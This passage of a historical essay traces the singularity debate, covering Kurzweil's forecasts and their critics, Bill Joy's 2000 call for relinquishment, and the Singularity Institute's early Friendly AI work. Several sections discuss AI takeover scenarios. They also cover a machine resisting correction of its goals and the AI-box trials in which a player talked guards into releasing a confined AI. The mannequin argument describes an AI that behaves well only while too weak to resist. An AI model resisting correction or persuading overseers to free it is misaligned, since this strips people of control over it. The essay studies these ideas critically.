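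In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess thought Kurzweil's reasoning quickly became absurd. Kurzweil had claimed that the twentieth century's progress equaled 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the world would make as much progress again in 14 years and then in seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But when the rate doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. Bess's broader point, that exponential growth can't continue indefinitely in practice, doesn't depend on the halving.

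### Looking past the horizon

Vinge thought nobody could see beyond the singularity. Kurzweil wrote that in the 1980s he too had found it hard to look past the arrival of superhuman machines, but that twenty years of thinking about it had changed his mind. He describes the singularity as a very steep part of a smooth curve. Growth rates stay finite throughout, and the change looks like a break in history only to people who can't keep up.

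In the 1999 book he expected that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge questions them in writing and tries to tell them from people. In *The Singularity Is Near* he put the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would buy a billion machines at $1,000 each. If each machine matched all human brains together, their total capacity would be a billion times that of humanity.

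The book's appendix dates such machines to around 2049. Nothing special happens to the curve in either year, and a reader who thought a millionfold increase was enough could use the same formula to choose 2042. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is earlier, but it refers to the first superhuman intelligence, which Kurzweil also expected well before his singularity.

Vinge and Kurzweil differed most about the likely outcome for humans. In the best future Vinge could imagine, unaltered people might get "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Kurzweil thought something like this was likely, and expected superhuman minds to seem like "transcendent servants" to biological humans, whose wishes would take up only a trivial part of the machines' attention. He expected most people to merge with the machines, using tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to link neurons to computers. He argued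 that the resulting intelligence would still be human because it would have grown out of human civilization.

This is the least convincing part of his case. Human engineers can build a machine that shares none of their aims, like Bostrom's builder of park benches. Merging with machines doesn't solve the problem either. Kurzweil expected biological thinking to stay at its present level while machine thinking became trillions of trillions of times more powerful by 2099, so the biological part of a merged mind would be vanishingly small. Whether that mind still cared about human beings would depend on the aims of the machine part.

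### Danger and defence

Kurzweil also warned that a college laboratory would soon be able to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that self-replicating nanobots could multiply like a cancer and threaten everything physical. He added that governments, extremists or even one clever individual might put undetectable nanobots in the water supply to monitor or control people's thoughts.

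Kurzweil agreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy that such technologies were feasible, but rejected Joy's proposal to give some of them up. He argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He also argued that economic competition would keep technology advancing, and that stopping it would require abolishing capitalism. He accepted narrower limits, such as the Foresight Institute's guideline against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He supported Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators, technological "immune systems" and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

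Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. They replicate themselves, but defences had kept the damage far below the benefits of computers and networks. Viruses don't usually kill people, but Kurzweil argued that this strengthened his point, since society would respond much more seriously to a lethal threat. However, programmers built their defences by learning from repeated attacks, and people may not survive the first release of a sufficiently dangerous replicator to learn from it.

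The essay's chapter on dangers doesn't discuss a superintelligence that pursues harmful goals of its own. Kurzweil knew that superior machines alarmed many people, but he expected the merger of humans and machines to resolve this concern. He wrote that the singularity was "not a grave danger to be avoided" and called it the goal of our civilization.

### The critics and his replies

Critics have attacked Kurzweil's choice of milestones. People who list the great events of history remember more of the recent ones and divide them more finely, so the intervals between events will seem to shrink even if progress is steady. In 2005 Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, all of which show acceleration. This rules out the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but the bias remains because everybody who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same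 date.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected such lists himself. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen of them and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. The two are hard to tell apart early on, because a standard S-curve that is a tenth of the way to its ceiling grows only 10% slower than a pure exponential.

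Kurzweil had always said that individual technologies level off, but he argued that new ones replace them. By his count, this had happened four times in computing. That is a good record, but it covers one industry in one century and can't guarantee that a replacement will be ready every time. He also argued that the resources behind this growth are practically unlimited, because they consist of human ingenuity and the tools produced by earlier stages. This argument leaves out the problem that each advance requires more resources than the last, which Hanson had pressed Vinge about in 1998.

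Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that the singularity would come by 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that better hardware would not be enough to produce machine intelligence, because software doesn't improve exponentially and neuroscience faces a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain reveals complications that make the next one harder.

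Kurzweil had already called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in 2001. He proposed to get the software by copying the design of the brain, with nanobots scanning it from the inside by about 2030. He thought the design must be fairly simple because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, or perhaps 100 million without the repetition, which he said was about the size of Microsoft Word. He used the genome argument again in his reply to Allen. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

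The planning example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, at least when researchers already know exactly what they want to compute. The genome argument is weaker. The genome's size limits how much information the brain's initial design contains, but it is a poor guide to how hard that information is to work out. Even a short program can be very hard to understand, and the genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of experience.

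Kurzweil also applied his law to the stock market. He opened the 2001 essay by promising readers $40 trillion, and later explained that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth. He expected this to happen gradually, as a "strong continuing updraft" over several years, but American share prices fell until the autumn of 2002.

### A wider public

*Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine profile, called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a best-seller and credited it with reviving the debate about machine intelligence. The critic Edward Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, found it "extremely suggestive" that technological change might follow its own pace regardless of particular inventions, but he wasn't convinced that machines would take the path Kurzweil described. In February 2001, after a member of the extropians' mailing list had called the essay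 pretty good, J. R. Molloy copied it to the list in case it disappeared from the Internet. Kurzweil later played a part in the Singularity Institute.

By the time Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, his admirers included people who ran AI companies. The publisher's sample of the book carries praise from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Kurzweil kept both of his dates in the book and still expected people to merge with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 this merger will multiply our intelligence a billionfold.

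## Bill Joy's warning and the replies, 2000 to 2003

Many people first heard of forecasts like Kurzweil's through a warning. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, believed much of what Kurzweil said about future machines and was horrified by it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct, and that people should give up some of the research.

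Joy had written a good part of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create Java, so critics couldn't easily call him an enemy of technology. Karin (2000), who ran a national supercomputing partnership, reported that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. On *Wired*'s letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), the editors described an "overwhelming outpouring" of responses.

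### A conversation in a hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998, Joy and Kurzweil spoke at a technology conference called Telecosm. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle when Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed an argument from their panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such machines as science fiction, and was surprised to hear a strong case for them from someone he respected.

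Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was about to come out. One passage troubled Joy most. It describes machines taking over without rebelling, as people let them make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society is so complex that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people do keep control, a tiny elite holds it and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

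Joy found a similar prospect in Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue for another 30 years, and that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to a doubling every 18 months.

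### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and the word "singularity" does not appear in the body of his essay. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared a different danger, self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which blows up only once, one engineered germ or tiny robot can become many.

A rough calculation shows why this worried people. Suppose a replicator weighs as much as a bacterium, about 10^-15 kilograms, and copies itself every hour. After 100 doublings, or just over four days, its descendants would weigh about 10^15 kilograms, roughly as much as all life on Earth. Drexler had warned of artificial "bacteria" that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario nanotechnologists called "gray goo". But the calculation assumes that every copy finds energy and raw materials, and that nothing destroys it.

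Joy also argued that using the new technologies would require only knowledge. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. He expected small groups, or even individuals, to be able to cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" without rare materials or large programmes.

This claim is most plausible for germs, which already copy themselves. Nobody in 2000 knew how to build a nanotechnological replicator or what equipment it would take. The claim is least plausible for robots. By Joy's own account, intelligent robots could not be built until chips were much better, and chip factories are among the most expensive in the world. He wrote that it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but such a species would also have to run those factories.

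Joy then ruled out the alternatives to stopping. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to protect the biosphere, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also claimed that developing defences against genetic engineering and robotics would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He gave no argument for this claim, and it seems wrong about germs, since vaccines and disease monitoring are defences that don't threaten the biosphere.

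That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international ban in 1972. This precedent is weaker than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States had also concluded that developing such weapons would make it less secure, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up research they expected to profit from. He admitted that the new technologies don't divide neatly into commercial and military uses. Inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy, and scientists would need an ethical oath and the courage to report violations.

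Joy wrote at greater length about the atomic bomb, a discouraging example. The physicists kept working on it after Germany surrendered, a plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Joy concluded that people had to act earlier this time.

### The Stanford discussion

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and others together at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* (2000), an attendee's report from the Ceptual Institute, put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter said he had chosen speakers who took machine minds seriously because he didn't want another debate about whether computers could be conscious. As a result, Joy had little support for stopping the research.

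Hofstadter described two routes to destruction, according to notes by Craig Kaplan in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). Intelligent machines take over the Earth on the "High IQ" route, and mindless nanotechnology consumes it on the "Low IQ" route. Joy's essay does not separate these dangers, but they require different defences, because people can study a mindless replicator and learn to stop it, while a superintelligent opponent could also study the people trying to stop it.

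Moravec accepted Joy's claim that the technologies needed no special materials, but drew the opposite conclusion. In organism.earth's transcript of his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he puts the chance of stopping them at "essentially zero", because they are easy to develop on a small scale and any company that gets slightly ahead grows at its rivals' expense. This is the most serious difficulty for Joy, because if knowledge is enough to make a weapon, the danger is greater but a ban is also much harder to enforce.

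Moravec's remedy was to respond after an attack. If somebody released an engineered disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work against it as had created it, though he accepted that it might do considerable damage first. That approach might work against a disease that spreads slowly enough, but it would not work against machines that outthink the people responding.

The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle argued that without research people would not know what they were talking about, that "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and that it could save lives. He wanted to find out whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour. Ceptual Institute's reporter remembered the question as about nanotechnology, but in both accounts Merkle had no good answer. Joy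 had found a weak point in Merkle's argument, because finding out which side a technology favours only helps if people are willing to stop if the answer is attack.

John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms, took a position between the two sides. He doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware. He also wanted organizations to discuss and regulate the dangers, so that nobody made a mistake too big to recover from.

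Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a fake press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development, and the audience laughed. Within half an hour he conceded that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive. The following January, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication and criticised the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos for being too sceptical of them.

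Joy and Kurzweil therefore disagreed mainly about the remedy. Society would lose much less from Kurzweil's narrow limits and better defences than from giving up whole lines of research. But engineers who can build a safe replicator already know most of what they need to build a dangerous one, so his approach depends on defenders keeping up with new dangers.

### The social forces Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They wrote that Joy saw no controls on the technological juggernaut because he looked at technology in isolation. Their example was nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then greatly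 slowed the industry.

Brown and Duguid (2001) added more cases in a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*. They noted that experts in 1974 had expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and that there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the corn got into the wrong crops.

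These cases show that public pressure can restrain large companies that need customers. But Joy also worried about lone attackers, who don't need customers. And governments kept thousands of nuclear weapons even as the nuclear power industry stalled.

Brown and Duguid had a better answer to the arithmetic of self-replication. Thomas Malthus had extrapolated population growth in the same way. His figures implied 256 times as many people by 2000, but the actual increase was about sixfold. Replicators depend on their surroundings, and Merkle himself had said that artificial ones would work only in carefully controlled environments. People could therefore contain them by controlling those environments. This argument is reassuring about laboratory accidents with early nanotechnology, but less so about engineered germs, which start from organisms that already thrive in the wild.

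Brown and Duguid thought futurists discussing robots tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if all the steps after the first were trivial. They cited a 2000 MIT conference on humanoid robots where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, collectively answered zero. Brown and Duguid also wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's ability to learn and use language. That part of their case is weaker now, since machines can learn and use language well enough to hold long conversations.

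They also warned that exaggerated threats can do harm. Malthus's forecast helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, and fear of new technologies might make civil liberties seem like an expendable luxury. But their social brakes work only if someone is alarmed enough to use them. They admitted that warnings can help prevent the predicted disasters, and they thanked Joy for his.

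### Lanier on bad software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecast that Joy and Kurzweil shared. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers believed that people are only patterns of information, and that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. The most dramatic belief was that computers would become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier said that many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of this.

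Lanier thought believers had confused ideal computers with real ones, which break for obscure reasons and are constrained by old design decisions. Somebody would have to write the software that starts computers designing their own successors, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that humans could. Believers therefore hoped software would evolve by itself, which he considered intellectual laziness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, he joked that the more likely future was a "Planet of Help Desks".

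Lanier was right that faster chips don't make programs better by themselves. But he also dismissed the general idea that machines could become capable without detailed instructions, which turned out to be the productive one. Today's AI systems acquire most of their abilities by training on data rather than from rules programmers write line by line, and more computing power has made that training far more effective.

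Joy had also struggled with unreliable software throughout his career, and it made him more afraid. He thought that people who overestimate their ability to design things were unlikely to get such powerful technologies right. Both men could be correct, because poor software might delay superintelligent machines and also make them more dangerous. In a later part of the Edge version of *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier argued that bad software would keep biological engineering expensive. He wrote that if near-immortality ever became cheap, the biological weapons Joy feared would too.

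### What came of the essay

In June 2000, after Joy's essay appeared, the Foresight Institute published guidelines for the safe development of nanotechnology. Its announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), traces them to a workshop in February 1999, more than a year before the essay. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces their history to Drexler's first book and to discussions among Foresight members throughout the 1990s.

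Rothblatt summarised the rules in a flowchart. A nanotechnology that doesn't replicate is acceptable if it is healthy for workers, the public and the environment and doesn't threaten national security. If it does replicate, the next question is whether it does so in a controlled environment. The rules were voluntary, applied to machines that nobody could yet build, and did not cover AI. In the fourth version, the Foresight Institute turned them into scorecards on which companies, professionals and regulators could assess themselves. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, was still revising them six years after they were first published.

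Joy had raised the issues at two Aspen Institute events, which bring leaders together to discuss public questions. He also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences address the issues alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. No lasting organisation for AI safety seems to have come from either effort. The Singularity Institute was founded three months after the essay appeared, but Yudkowsky had already published his plans in January and wanted AI to arrive sooner.

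Joy complained that others who knew about the dangers either were "strangely silent" or told him that experts had said it all before. He answered that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting". But readers who agreed with him had no obvious course of action. Relinquishment needed nearly universal agreement, because one laboratory that carried on could undo it. An individual could refuse to do dangerous work or campaign for a treaty that nobody had drafted. Brown and Duguid thought individual refusals looked weak beside the threat Joy described.

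Joy also lacked natural allies. Activists who opposed modified crops had products to boycott, but no one was selling superintelligent robots. Most people who expected such robots wanted them, as did much of the audience at Stanford. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, a nanotechnology enthusiast, took the dangers seriously, but in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000) he still expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

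A project to build safe AI could start with a few programmers and a donor, without agreement from governments or rival laboratories. Believers in the singularity could support such a project without giving up their hopes, and people who agreed with Vinge and Moravec that nobody could stop the research could still try to make AI safe. Calls to slow AI gained organised support only in the 2020s, when millions of people were using it.

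## The Singularity Institute turns from speed to safety, 2000 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later became Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build a machine that could improve itself, and to build it soon. Within a year Yudkowsky was arguing that such a machine could wipe out humanity unless its designers gave it the right goals beforehand. He still wanted to build it, but much of his work was now about what goals it should have.

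### A very small organisation

Sources differ on the exact day. Timelines gives 27 July, while *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, gives 22 July. *Transparency and Financials*, a page from the institute under its later name, MIRI, gives only the year, so the day remains uncertain.

On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Charities fill in these forms after the year has ended, so the wording doesn't show that the founders were already talking about "Friendly" AI in July 2000.

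The Atkinses provided the first money. The institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001, and Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". Most donors were transhumanists and futurists, and the sums were small. The tax forms for 2002 to 2004 list grants to Yudkowsky for his AI research, with a note that no public funds went into them because he was also an officer. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000. In 2005 the institute put its programme costs at about $72,000. Its accounts for that year imply a closing balance of $165,284, but the next form opens with $95,105. The gap is close to the programme costs, so the earlier figures may omit them.

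Yudkowsky was the only full-time employee until March 2004, when the institute hired Tyler Emerson as executive director. A second researcher, the British software engineer Michael Wilson, joined that June. In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived.

### When the aim changed

In the 1990s Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) called this a "huge philosophical blunder" he had made at sixteen. He had thought he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". By 2004 he expected such a process to pursue whatever target its design happened to give it. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and greater intelligence would only make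 it better at producing them.

Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He turned twenty in September 1999, so if he remembered correctly, he admitted it between then and September 2000. In January 2000 he was still willing to accept singularitarians who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity. He therefore probably turned to safety later that year, around the time he founded the institute.

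Yudkowsky's publications fit this account reasonably well. He released the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a superhuman machine, in May 2000 and revised it that September. Timelines says the design would keep an AI's goals "human-aligned" as it improved itself, though that term comes from a later period. He then spent about eight months on *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of the AI's goals. He published a draft in April 2001, and the institute released the finished version in June, along with guidelines for other AI developers.

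The institute kept its old aim alongside the new one. Yudkowsky wrote in an April 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" and that it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

The surviving documents show that safety was central to the Singularity Institute by the spring of 2001, but not that it was the reason for founding the institute. Encyclopedias often date the institute's focus on risk to 2005, about four years too late. By May 2004 it was already calling itself "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research" in the newsletter *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004). Its tax forms listed building an AI as a purpose through 2006, so 2005 doesn't mark the end of that plan either. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an older encyclopedia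 article, makes the opposite mistake by stating that the founders set out in 2000 to develop safe AI.

### A machine that rewrites itself

The institute planned to build the "seed AI" that Yudkowsky had described in January 2000. Programmers would write the first version and teach it. The AI would then look for a better way to do some part of its own thinking, test the change and adopt it if it worked.

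The plan had the same gap as Good's argument, since improvements might become too hard to find well before the AI reached human ability. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky theorised that such a mind would be a "complex supersystem" of specialised, interdependent parts, but knowing the parts isn't enough to predict how quickly improvements will become harder to find.

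In July 2001 the institute also started work on Flare, a programming language meant for seed AI. It abandoned the project within two years, having decided that inventing a new language reflected ignorance of the theory the problem needed. In late 2005 full-scale programming had still not begun, though the institute tentatively planned to use C++ or Java for it, and there was no seed AI on which to test the ideas about goals.

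### Goals that people can correct

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted this definition to hold for machines far beyond human ability, because he thought an AI might pass through the human level very quickly. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is limited or believes something false. He also advised designers to assume that they could not restrain the AI by force, so its safety had to depend on its goals.

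Yudkowsky spends much of the book arguing against picturing AIs as people. In his view, selfishness and the urge to rebel are products of human evolution, so an AI would lack them unless somebody put them in. This makes a robot uprising seem less likely, but by the same argument an AI would also lack empathy. Yudkowsky could therefore no longer assume, as he had in 1996, that an AI would develop a conscience by itself.

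He also thought programmers should tell the AI what they ultimately care about, rather than give it a list of commands, and let it work out what follows. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer deaths and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller should find out the answer and act on it.

The difficulty is that programmers will make mistakes, and a machine with a fixed goal will resist having them fixed. It can predict that a version of itself with a different goal would achieve less of what it wants now. Yudkowsky looked for a goal system that would accept correction and would keep accepting it as the AI rewrote its own code. He proposed three main features:

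- Under "external reference semantics", the AI treats its current goals as a best guess about something outside itself that its programmers were trying to describe. Their statements are evidence about it, and so are their corrections.
- A "shaper network" contains the principles that people use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency and lack of bias, so the AI can apply them to cases its programmers never considered.
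- Under "causal validity semantics", the AI examines how it came to have each goal. If a goal came from a typing error or a misunderstanding, the AI has a reason to drop it.

A small calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how a correction could work. Programmers tell an AI to prevent traffic deaths. It thinks there is a 90% chance that they meant this literally and a 10% chance that they also want people to be able to travel. It proposes to close all the roads, and they object. Suppose they would object 95% of the time if they care about travel, and only 5% of the time if they don't. The chance that they care about travel is now

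0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

so the AI has a reason of its own to leave the roads open. A machine with the literal goal built in would treat the same objection as an obstacle.

But the method works only if the AI reads the evidence correctly. An AI that began 99.99% sure of the literal meaning would still be 99.8% sure after the objection, and would close the roads. Programmers also have to tell it what counts as an objection and how much weight to give one, and a mistake in those instructions would distort every later correction.

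Yudkowsky also suggested a safeguard called a "controlled ascent". According to the Alignment Forum's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the programmers would ask an AI on the verge of a hard takeoff, a very fast rise in its intelligence, to wait while they caught up. This could give them time to find a mistake, but only if the AI's goals were already good enough for it to agree.

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The full definition of Friendliness also required an AI to separate what all humans share from individual personality, which he thought only a superintelligence could do. But the AI would need values to guide its learning long before it became superintelligent.

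Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, largely agreed, calling his book "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform. He also wrote that until a young AI was ready, it should stay out of the real world or, if it had to act, do what its programmers told it. That precaution is sensible, but it doesn't supply the missing definitions. Hibbard (2006) later quoted him as wanting all links to the book redirected to a newer chapter of his.

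### Asking what people would want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way to specify goals without listing them, which he first called "collective volition" and then "coherent extrapolated volition". Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but leave him disappointed. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which in this case is box B.

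An AI built on this idea would do the same for everybody, on much harder questions:

- It would model people's minds in detail.
- It would predict what they would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together.
- It would estimate how reliable each prediction is. "Spread" measures how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" measures how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
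- It would act where the predicted wishes of humanity agree strongly, and otherwise leave people's options open.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the weights. He also wanted the AI to act more readily on a warning than on a positive request. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

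The proposal was meant to avoid a problem with any short list of moral rules. By Yudkowsky's account, human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them might keep people safe but take away their freedom. The proposal was also meant to keep the programmers from ruling the world, since their wishes would count no more than anyone else's. They would supply only a starting procedure, which humanity's predicted wishes could replace or shut down. Yudkowsky told the SL4 list in June 2004 that collective volition would determine what the AI's own code should be, rather than serve as an outside standard for the AI to satisfy.

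The programmers still have a great deal of influence, however, because they must define what it means to know more, or to be closer to the person one would like to be, before anyone can consult the result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final answers, in which case the outcome would depend on which definition a small team chose. He also gave no method for predicting what billions of people would want after years of moral growth, and wrote that ordinary programming techniques would be hopeless.

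Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that these predictions would ever converge. The AI was supposed to shut itself down if they didn't, and he asked what would then stop someone else from building a superintelligence by another method. This is a serious problem because Yudkowsky was hurrying on the grounds that careless projects would eventually build a superintelligence, and a safe shutdown would leave the world exposed to them again.

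Yudkowsky withdrew part of his coherent extrapolated volition proposal before he had finished presenting it. Within two days he decided that he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant one. He dropped the rules about strong agreement and cautious action from the starting procedure because they might make it too hard for people to replace his first attempt. He left the old text in and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept the central idea, so LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* overstates the change when it claims that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately.

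### From a runaway to a research programme

Yudkowsky's priorities depended on his belief in a runaway, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days. No rival would then have time to catch up, and the first such system might control what happens to everyone. If nobody could stop or repair it afterwards, its goals would have to be right before it started. Researchers would therefore need a theory of goals before anyone learned how to build the machine. A small group could also determine the outcome by finishing first with the right design.

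He made this dependence explicit in his reply to Hibbard, where he listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. One was that there would be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, only new tools that everybody acquired at about the same rate. He wrote that he did not worry about programs incapable of rapid self-improvement, even if they had major social effects, and that he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

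The claim that the first system decides everything depends most on speed, because in a slow takeoff rivals can catch up and governments can intervene. Even after a very fast takeoff, the first AI could not decide everything if it had no way to act on the world. Yudkowsky tried to show that confinement would fail by playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who acted as guards. He persuaded Nathan Russell and David McFadzean to let him out in March and July 2002, and Carl Shulman in 2005. These trials show that a determined person can sometimes persuade a guard. But they involved one player and three guards, and he kept the conversations private, so nobody else can tell whether better rules would have kept the AI confined.

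A slow takeoff would also give people a chance to find and correct bad goals while machines were still weak. Hibbard had proposed rewarding AIs for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Hibbard quoted, that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the same goal. The design would appear to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. If he was right, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of good goals, and there would still be a case, though a weaker one, for getting the goals right early even if takeoff were slow.

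In his 2005 critique, Hibbard objected that such examples assume a superintelligent machine that can't tell a human from a doll. This misses the main difficulty, which is that a machine may know a mannequin isn't a person and still make more mannequins if its reward depends on smiles. Hibbard's stronger argument was that designers could use a better model of human happiness than a picture of a face. The question is then whether they can specify happiness well enough, which extrapolated volition was supposed to avoid.

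Yudkowsky also argued that theory had to come first because dangerous AI is easier to build than safe AI. He thought more computing power would help people build dangerous AI by trial and error but would not help them build Friendly AI. The order matters less in a slow takeoff, because safety researchers can experiment on each generation of machines before the next one arrives. In a fast takeoff, they have to work out the goals of a mind whose design nobody knows yet. But theory written that early might not fit the first machine that works. *Creating Friendly AI* relied on the institute's 2001 theory of intelligence, which Yudkowsky was already revising in 2002.

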